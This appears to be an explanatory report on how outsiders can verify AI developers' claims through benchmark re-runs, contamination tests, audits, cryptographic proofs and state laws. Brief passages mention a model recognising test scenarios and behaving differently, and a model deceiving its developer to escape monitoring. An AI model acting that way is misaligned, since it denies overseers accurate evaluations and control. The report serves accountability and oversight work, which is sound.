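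OpenAI says that benchmarks also measure "less visible choices about API settings, harness design, and prompting", and that its settings match how customers use the model. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, since a customer wants to know how well the model works with its usual software, while someone ranking models needs to test them all under the same conditions.

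In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both its official harness and OpenAI's settings, and promised to publish both kinds of score in future, clearly labelled. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with the official harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With OpenAI's settings, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". Someone who knew only the name of the model and the benchmark could repeat the test honestly and get almost any of these results.

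Leaving out the harness misled readers almost immediately. Many reports, including The Next Web's launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web later corrected the comparison in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

### How big a gap has to be

Even with identical settings, a model's score varies from run to run. For claim (a), the variation is largest if the model is equally unsure of every question, with a 71.5% chance of getting each one right. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance variation, is then:

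√(0.715 × 0.285 / 198) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points

When the developer and the outsider each run the test once, both scores vary, so the standard error of the difference is √2 × 3.2, or about 4.5 points. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if it exceeds 1.96 times that, or about 9 points. An outsider's score of 65% would therefore not contradict the developer's, but a score of 60% would.

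Real models are more consistent than this. Suppose the model always gets 118 questions right, always gets 33 wrong and has an even chance on the other 47. Its average is still 71.5%, but only the 47 uncertain questions add any noise, and the standard error falls to 1.7 points. Repeating the test helps as well:

| Developer's runs | Outsider's runs | Gap needed if every question is equally uncertain | Gap needed if only 47 are uncertain |
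|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.9 points | 4.8 points |
| 2 | 2 | 6.3 points | 3.4 points |
| 2 | 16 | 4.7 points | 2.5 points |
| 16 | 16 | 2.2 points | 1.2 points |

No single full run can give exactly 71.5%, so the developer may well have averaged two. In that case, noise in the developer's score limits how much the outsider can reduce the margin with extra runs. An exaggeration of about 3 points, such as the one from picking the best of ten checkpoints, could easily go unnoticed.

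Epoch AI compared reported GPQA Diamond scores with its own results for eight leading models and found no significant differences. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek's R1, which has the same reported score as the invented model, got 71.7% in Epoch AI's tests.

This is good evidence against large exaggerations, but not against small ones. Epoch AI used standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points. If it ran these models 16 times, as it does with most, run-to-run noise could account for less than one point of that. The rest would come from the choice of test questions, which should not matter when both sides use the same ones. Developers supplied seven of the eight scores, and six of those were higher than Epoch AI's. If each developer's score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch AI's, six or more of the seven would be above it about 6% of the time.

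### Whether the public gets the model that was tested

Developers and outside evaluators sometimes test different versions of a model. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model could solve about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025 and got about 10%. According to Dataconomy, OpenAI explained that the released version was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and speed. OpenAI had also published a lower score in December, which matched Epoch AI's.

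The best-known case is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Meta entered Chatbot Arena with a version of the model customised to please voters. It admitted promoting scores from a version that differed from the one it gave developers, according to GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025), but denied artificially boosting its results this way, Forlini reports. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results. The downloadable version did about as well on GPQA Diamond as Meta had reported, so the clearest mismatch was on the leaderboard.

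#### Comparing two sets of answers

An outsider can test whether two services run the same model without knowing anything about how either works. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed this method:

1. Choose about 25 prompts, such as the openings of Wikipedia passages for the model to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the service, and ten from a reference copy of the model.
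3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, counting the positions where they have the same character.
4. Add the average match within each group, then subtract twice the average match between the groups.
5. Shuffle the answers between the groups many times to see how large a result chance alone would produce.

Suppose two reference answers match in 20 places on average, two answers from the service match in 24, and a reference answer and a service answer match in 19. The result is 20 + 24 − 2 × 19 = 6. If both groups came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero.

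Gao and colleagues checked 31 services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024 against the weights Meta published. Eleven gave significantly different answers. A failure does not prove bad faith, since the company may have compressed the model to save money or made a mistake in its settings. Each audit cost less than a dollar. As the paper discloses, Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested. All of Together AI's services passed.

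Later researchers have looked for subtler substitutions, such as sending one request in ten to a cheaper model. Honest companies use different temperatures and hidden instructions, so a test has to allow for these differences without missing the cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) adapted the method of Gao and colleagues to do this, but the adapted method never detected a 10% substitution from 200 requests. The paper's own method looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give. It detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but it needs the advertised model's weights.

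Outsiders can compare a reseller's version of a closed model with the developer's own service. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask both to pick from short lists of numbers, letters or colours, because each model picks some items more often than others. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents. A change of settings can trigger a false alarm, and a reseller that recognises the questions can send only those to the real model.

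Anyone repeating a developer's tests through an unofficial reseller may be testing a different model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 187 research papers that had used such resellers. They tested 24 models sold by three of these services, and 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on a medical exam through Google's own service but about 37% through the resellers.

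Even using the developer's own service, an outsider can't confirm claim (a). They can save some answers on release day and check later whether the model has changed, but they have no answers from the model that the developer tested. The developer could fix this by publishing that model's 198 answers with the score. Outsiders could then compare them with the public model's answers and check the grading.

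Sometimes the developer openly sends requests to another model. When independent organisations tested Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. A score measured without these safeguards would apply to a model that the public can't use.

### Questions the model has already seen

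A score can be correct and repeatable but still misleading. Suppose the invented developer's training data contained 50 of the 198 questions with their answers, and the model memorised all 50. If it also gets 92 of the other 148 right, it scores 142, or 71.7%, but it would score about 62% on new questions. Re-running the test would reproduce the inflated score, because the model would give the same memorised answers.

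This problem is known as contamination. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, introduced the test that compares the published order of the questions with shuffled orders. For claim (a), it could work like this:

1. Divide the 198 questions into 20 groups of about ten, keeping the published order.
2. Measure the log-probability that the model assigns to each group's text.
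3. Shuffle the questions within each group 50 times, and average the log-probabilities of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract that average from the figure for the published order, and use a t-test to check whether the differences are above zero on average.

Oren and colleagues tried this on a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained on ordinary text mixed with ten sets of test questions. The method detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data, but none of the three that appeared once. In further experiments, it needed about four copies of a set to detect it. The smallest set it detected in the main experiment had 544 questions, so a set of 198 would probably be harder to detect. Like most tests for training data, the method needs the model's probabilities.

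They then tested several public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, was 0.001, which was borderline given how many tests they ran. A clean result means only that the model probably did not see the file many times.

Newer methods have not solved this. Braun describes one that reads a model's internal activations, as Braun's own method does. On models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated, it scored only 0.54 and 0.52 at detecting questions that appeared once or twice in the training data, where guessing scores 0.5. Even a reliable detector would not show how much contamination had inflated a model's benchmark score, because a model can memorise a question without using the memory to answer it.

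New or secret questions offer better protection. ARC Prize reports record-high scores only on unpublished tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). But the questions have to be secret from the developer too. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems and can see the questions and solutions for all but 50.

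A model can also find answers during the test. Coding benchmarks often use old bugs whose fixes are online or in the project's history. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, blocked access to both sources on one such benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell by 9.1 points and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell by 7.5, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell by less than one. So a disclosure should state whether the model had internet access.

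### What outsiders cannot query

All these checks need a model that outsiders can use. Epoch AI, for example, has no results of its own for models that companies use only internally. A company may give such a model access to its code and computers long before release, and outsiders can't tell from the public product what the model is allowed to do there or who supervises it. They also can't tell whether staff followed the company's safety procedures. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

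Claim (d) is especially hard to check this way. Developers keep many dangerous-capability tests secret because the questions could help someone build a weapon. Even if an outsider had the questions, the public model would refuse to answer many of them. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

Some evaluators get more access. OpenAI gave the independent evaluator METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards for its June 2026 evaluation, and let it read the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report before publication.

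## Audits and technical proofs based on internal records

Outsiders can't check some claims by examining a model's answers. For example, a developer may claim that it reported every test it ran, that a safeguard was on, or that its staff followed the company's procedure before a release. Even if outsiders repeated all twelve dangerous-capability tests in claim (d), they wouldn't learn whether the developer had run a thirteenth and not reported it.

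Developers can also be wrong about their own safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the gap lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it. The Next Web's headline gives the scale: *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. People testing the public product would probably have missed the gap because it affected conversations with contractors.

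The evidence for such claims is in logs, settings, internal messages and the memories of staff. An outsider can be given access to this evidence and report on it, or the developer can use cryptography or special hardware to prove a fact about the evidence without revealing it.

### How an audit works

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues define an audit as rigorous checking by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. For claim (d), it might go like this:

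1. Agree on the scope. The contract names the claims, models and period that the auditor will examine.
2. Get access. The auditor needs the test logs, a list of the jobs that ran on the company's computers, the documents behind the release decision, and interviews with the people who ran the tests.
3. Draw a sample. No auditor can read every record, so the auditor picks some at random.
4. Trace the claims. The auditor follows each of the twelve published results back to its log and checks the model version, the score and the threshold. Then the auditor works in the other direction, from the sampled jobs to the published results, and asks about any test that has no result.
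5. Share the draft findings. The company can correct factual errors, and the auditor records its objections.
6. Publish. The company's board gets the full report. The public gets a summary, which the auditor confirms is fair.

If the contract covers only the released model, the auditor may confirm that its safeguards work but never learn of an internal version without them, and so misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to widen the scope during the audit, and to assume the worst if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may.

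Tracing a published result back to its log can expose a false claim. Only tracing from the logs to the published results can expose an omission, and a small sample may easily miss one. Suppose the computer records list 400 test jobs, and three of them belong to tests that the developer left out. The chance that a random sample of 60 jobs includes at least one of the three is:

1 − (340 × 339 × 338) / (400 × 399 × 398) ≈ 0.39

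The auditor would have to check 200 jobs to raise this to 88%. Widespread carelessness is much easier to find. If 40 of the 400 records contained errors, a sample of 60 would almost certainly include at least one.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary a lot in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much readers can rely on a given audit. The costs they give are their own loose estimates.

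| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor can find | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with its filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Glaring problems. The auditor mostly takes the company's word. | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the model's workings, samples of training and test logs, decision records, past incidents, interviews | Carelessness and cherry-picked results in the areas sampled | $1 million or more |
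| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, the training data, internal messages about safety, any relevant member of staff | Most concealment, unless someone has tampered with the monitoring or several parties collude | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, inspections of hardware and unannounced visits | Deliberate deception by a company with large resources | Several million dollars a year |

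At AAL-1, an auditor of claim (d) would probably accept the developer's statement that it ran twelve tests. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the tests and search a sample of the logs for others, with the odds of finding them described above. The two highest levels are the only ones at which the auditor would try to show that the records are complete.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 for the leading ones. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the demand for audits. They also know better than most people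 how little access evaluators usually get.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The best public examples come from METR, which has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe is low. These reviews are narrower than a full audit, because METR mainly judges Anthropic's argument and does not build a complete case of its own. In the first review, METR (2025) found that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company's team largely agreed with its reviewers but did not endorse every concern, and thought that more time and discussion could have settled some disagreements.

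#### A survey of sixteen people

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had done too well on most of the relevant tests for the results to rule anything out, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The company reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

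METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) traces this sentence back to the answers:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| First answers | 11 people thought it unlikely, 3 thought it likely and 2 thought it was already possible |
| After Anthropic contacted those five | 15 thought it unlikely and 1 had not directly answered the question |
| Published sentence | None of the participants thought the model met the threshold |

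Anthropic had published the first answers in the model's system card, so a reader who compared the two documents could have found the five dissenters. The missing answer came out only in Anthropic's correspondence with METR. METR (2026) originally classed the miscount as a significant issue, but removed the point from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence.

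METR also raised more serious objections than the one miscounted answer. The lowest option in the survey was "<50% chance", so 15 people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same result as 15 who put it at zero. Staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that it would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. Anthropic also contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, and they may have felt pressure to change their minds. METR found no sign of strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

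METR found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. It based that agreement on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A reader who saw only the conclusion about risk would have thought METR had endorsed Anthropic's argument.

#### Five redacted passages

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. METR read the unredacted text and asked more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought all five redactions were reasonable overall, but it noted that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information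 rather than intellectual property. It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm.

METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but disputed some of the evidence. It was mainly concerned that the model might recognise Anthropic's artificial test scenarios and behave differently in them. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic had missed in its assessment, which suggested there might be more.

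Some of what METR learned never appeared in the risk report. Anthropic privately told METR that one published set of experiments had methodological problems and that the model would probably score lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result and slightly more worried that other experiments contained errors. An outsider could not have discovered the problems from the text and would have struggled to repeat the experiments.

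The review also improved the disclosure before most people saw it. Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's first draft, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones.

### Independence, payment and confidentiality

Companies that choose and pay their own auditors can put pressure on them without making explicit demands. Brundage and colleagues warn that such audits can become rubber stamps, as they say happened in finance before the 2008 crisis. Insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy could pay for audits instead, but there is little evidence about which would work best. In other fields, auditors often try to get no more than 10 or 15% of their fees from one client. This would be difficult in AI because there are only a few frontier developers.

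METR avoids the payment problem because it is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies. It does disclose that the companies give it free use of their models, and it can't do much of its work without their cooperation.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes in unusual detail the compromises this cooperation involved. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to information about how staff used and monitored AI. No company had the right to approve the public report, but each could redact its own information, or leave the project silently before approving any of that information for publication. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.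 METR stands by its conclusions, but a lack of criticism in the report isn't evidence that a company did well.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the two 2026 reviews of its own reports, but did not. METR wants to replace the agreement that gave Anthropic this right with one covering only redactions. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that a review was under way. This worked a little like an entry in a registry, because outsiders could have noticed if a veto had kept the review from appearing. They would have had no such sign if a company had silently left the four-company project.

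Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives future reviewers broader rights. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. They must not have a financial interest in the company. But the policy requires a review only if a model passes the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public report is "significantly redacted". Anthropic's executives, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, decide whether the redactions are significant. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. It had not done so for the August 2026 report. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he would at least ask for one next time.

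The policy also commits Anthropic to a third-party check, about once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures. The policy states that the check will not cover substance, and a company can follow every procedure and still make a bad decision.

Developers have good reasons to limit access. An auditor could leak model weights or details of a safeguard, and one who works for several rivals could pass ideas between them. Privacy and export laws restrict what companies may share. Small companies may lack the staff for even a light audit. Anthropic notes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing risk reports, and calls its own reviews an experiment.

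Other industries handle equally sensitive information. Auditors can work on the company's premises, use its computers, or divide the material so that nobody sees all of it. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and that they discuss it by codename. These methods reduce the risk of a leak, but the public still has to trust the auditor's account of records it can't see.

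### Hash commitments

Technical proofs reduce the need for trust. The simplest is a commitment, in which the developer publishes a hash, a short code computed from its model's weights. An auditor who later receives the weights can use the hash to check that they are the same ones, because nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A developer could commit to a secret test plan in the same way.

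For training data, the developer can build a Merkle tree by hashing every document, hashing the resulting codes in pairs, and repeating the pairing until one code is left, which it publishes. To prove that the set includes a particular article, the developer reveals the article and the other codes needed to recompute the published one. For a set of a billion documents, the proof needs only about 30 of these codes, because 2^30 is about 1.07 billion. The publisher of news archive X could therefore confirm that the set contained one of its articles without seeing anyone else's data.

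Claim (c), that the training data did not include the archive, is harder to prove. In some hash trees, a document's content determines its place, so an empty place shows that the document is not in the dataset. But a copy with one extra comma would have a different place, so this check would miss it. The developer could also publish a hash of a dataset without the archive and train the model on a different one.

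### Attestation by secure hardware

A developer can connect committed files to a computation by using a chip that seals off part of its memory from the machine's owner. The chip hashes the program and the files that enter the sealed area. It signs the hashes with a secret key unique to the chip, and outsiders can check the signature against the manufacturer's records. The signed hashes are an attestation that a given program ran on given inputs.

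The method adds little computing time. In 2024, the company Phala Network measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 chips. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried H100s with PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, for evaluations in which both sides keep their material private. So far they have done this only with small models that are not in commercial use.

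Outsiders can trust an attestation only to the extent that the chip producing it is secure. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. For less than $1,000, they built a device that reads the data passing between a processor and its memory, and recovered keys that let them forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine. That requirement protects most users of cloud computing, but it is much less reassuring here because the developer being checked may own the machine. Auditors at AAL-4 would therefore inspect the hardware and take some of it apart to look for tampering.

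### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about hidden data with mathematics alone, so nobody has to trust a chip. It works because a calculation can be much easier to check than to do.

Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Redoing the multiplication in the ordinary way takes 10^12 small multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether:

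A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes about 3 × 10^8 multiplications, over 3,000 times fewer. If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Zero-knowledge systems combine ideas like this with commitments, so the checker can confirm the result without seeing the matrices.

The proof is quick to check but slow to make. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang took less than 15 minutes to generate a proof for one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters. Their proof was under 200 kilobytes.

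Proofs of training are much further from practical use. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and the invented developer's model is 7,000 times larger. Newer systems are probably faster, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues still thought zero-knowledge proofs needed more research before developers could use them at scale.

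### Proof-of-learning and forged training records

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) suggested a less compute-intensive way to prove how a developer trained a model. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data it used between one checkpoint and the next. A verifier picks some of the checkpoints, repeats the training steps that followed each one, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The verifier has to see the data and the checkpoints, so the method suits an auditor better than the public.

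The repeated steps rarely give exactly the same weights, because different machines round numbers differently. The verifier must therefore accept small differences, which forgers can exploit. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), Zhang, Liu and colleagues started with a finished model and constructed a false training history that passed the check, with less work than real training. *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), by Fang, Jia and colleagues, including several of the method's inventors, describes further weaknesses and argues that a guarantee against forgery would need a better theory of how training works.

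Forgers also have to make the false history fit the data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents checks based on a model's tendency to remember the text it has just trained on better than other text. If a checkpoint shows no sign of remembering the data that the developer recorded for that stage, the record is probably false. The checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time, but they are weaker than a mathematical proof because someone may invent an attack that evades them.

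### A score that anyone can confirm

Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs could turn claim (a) into a score that readers can check themselves. Suppose an independent institute writes a new 198-question test that it wants to keep secret from the public, while the developer wants to keep its weights secret from everyone.

1. The developer publishes a hash of the finished model's weights.
2. The institute publishes a hash of the questions and answers. Only then does it give the test to the developer, which can no longer train the committed model on it.
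3. They publish the program that will run the test, including the instructions to the model and the grading rules. A public lottery supplies the random numbers that the program needs, so the developer can't keep trying until it gets lucky.
4. The developer runs the program. The model gets 142 questions right, and the developer makes a zero-knowledge proof of the whole calculation.
5. Anyone can download the hashes, the program and the proof, and check them on an ordinary computer.

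A successful check confirms that this program, run with these weights on this test, produces a score of 142 out of 198. The reader does not see the weights or the questions. The check would have failed if the developer had claimed 150, or the 71.5% in claim (a).

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar scheme in *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs*. At 15 minutes per proof and one proof per question, proving the results for a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 50 hours. If the time grows in proportion to the model's size, the invented developer's model would take about eleven days, or longer if it reasoned at length before answering. Secure hardware could do this in little more time than an ordinary test takes and could keep the questions hidden from the developer too, but readers would have to trust the chip.

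Customers would also want to know that the model they use has the committed weights, and the developer could provide attestations from the servers that run it. The proof confirms only that the developer ran the program as published, so the program could still be badly designed.

### What the proofs cannot rule out

Such a proof shows that a particular computation used the committed inputs, but the developer could still have run other computations or left something out. A developer could commit to ten checkpoints, test them all and publish only the proof for the best one. For claim (d), it could publish twelve valid proofs and never mention the three tests that went badly.

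A proof of training that covered every step from random starting weights to the released model would be stronger evidence for claim (c), because it would show that only the committed data had shaped the model. But someone would still have to search that data for archive X, and might miss paraphrased articles.

To rule out hidden work, an auditor has to account for the company's computers as well as its files. If the developer has 10,000 chips, which provide about 88 million chip-hours a year, and the auditor can explain 99% of those hours, about 880,000 remain unexplained. That is too few to repeat the developer's stated training run, which took about 1.4 million chip-hours, but enough for more than 8,000 dangerous-capability tests of 100 chip-hours each.

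Accounting for computing power can therefore expose a large secret model much more easily than it can expose a missing test. An auditor looking for the three tests missing from claim (d) would probably do better to interview the people who ran them. Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying rewards to employees who report what their company has hidden.

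## Penalties for missing or false disclosures

An auditor or employee may discover the three dangerous-capability tests that the hypothetical developer left out of claim (d). Unless the developer is penalized for the omission, it has little reason to report such tests next time. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to medical journals about 58 faulty trial reports, but they mention only one formal correction.

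### When concealment pays

For a company that cares only about money, hiding a bad result pays when:

G > p × F

Here G is the gain from hiding the result, p is the chance that someone detects it, and F is the penalty.

Suppose publishing the three results would have delayed the model's release and cost the developer $20 million. In the audit example, a sample of 60 test jobs had a 39% chance of including at least one of the missing tests, and a sample of 200 had an 88% chance. The table shows the expected penalty, p × F, for two fines. The first is $1 million, California's limit for one violation. The second is $60 million, based on the EU's limit for large companies of 3% of revenue, for a developer with revenue of $2 billion. The last column shows the expected penalty if the regulator punishes only one in four detected cases.

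| Chance of detection | $1 million fine | $60 million fine | $60 million fine, one case in four punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | $0.4 million | $23.4 million | $5.9 million |
| 88% | $0.9 million | $52.8 million | $13.2 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $60 million | $15 million |

With the smaller fine, the developer profits from concealment even if detection is certain, so better audits would not change its decision. The larger fine is just enough to deter concealment at a 39% detection rate, but only if the regulator always acts on what it detects. If the regulator acts on one in four detected cases, the developer is $5 million better off hiding the tests even when detection is certain. At that rate of enforcement and 39% detection, the fine would have to be about $205 million to deter concealment.

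Real companies can also lose customers' trust and staff who don't want to work for a liar. Those losses belong in F too, and they may well be larger than the fine. Not all companies calculate this way, however. Anthropic has corrected system card errors so small that outsiders would probably never have noticed them.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The invented developer reported a fiftieth of that, so the law would not cover it. From here on, suppose that its next model exceeds that threshold and that the developer makes the same four claims. Suppose also that its revenue exceeded $500 million last year, which makes it a "large frontier developer" with extra duties.

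The developer then has to publish a framework that describes how it sets danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights and responds to incidents, among other topics. It must also publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control.

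The law doesn't prescribe a format. A developer that puts the required information in its system card has complied.

#### False statements and redactions

SB 53 bans developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. These bans do not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

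Of the four claims, only (d) clearly falls under this rule. An inflated benchmark score or a false denial about news archive X is not normally a statement about catastrophic risk, although other laws may apply. A false computing power figure in claim (b) could also hide that SB 53 covers the model. Under the law, when California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it is to consider whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers.

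Even claim (d) would make a difficult case. The sentence is literally true, so the state would have to argue that it was misleading. The developer could reply that it left out the other three tests in good faith because it thought they were badly designed. The state would have a simpler case if the developer's framework had promised all fifteen, because failing to follow the framework is itself a violation.

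Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This works like the "withheld" code in a form, except that an investigator can later find out what was removed.

#### Penalties and whistleblowers

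Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only large developers have to pay them. The penalty depends on severity, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation. If each missing test counted as a violation, the three would cost at most $3 million, far less than the $20 million gain. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million. A committee analysis from the California Legislature lists this reduction among several late amendments, along with the good-faith exception and the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections.

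Those protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that they were dismissed partly for reporting, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

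An employee who ran the three missing tests would probably qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections, but a contractor would not, and developers often bring in outside testers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments for narrowing eligibility. Employees who don't qualify can still use California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

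### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It copies much of SB 53, including the computing power and revenue thresholds, the good-faith exception and the redaction rules. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a system card satisfies the act's reporting rule too.

New York's penalties are somewhat higher. New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) sets the limit at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But the law firm Davis Polk notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped a proposal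 for third-party audits.

The Act does prescribe the contents of one disclosure. Large developers must file a statement giving their names, addresses and, if they are privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, so a developer that failed to file for a year could owe $365,000, about a third of the maximum for a first false statement about its safety framework. This requirement is much easier to enforce, because an official can see immediately whether the statement has arrived.

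New York has begun to hire the people who will enforce the Act. The office that will receive the reports got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It opened its registration portal on November 10 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

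Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also starts in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

### The EU's fines

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently break the rules. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose the same fine on a provider that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refuses access to a model for an evaluation.

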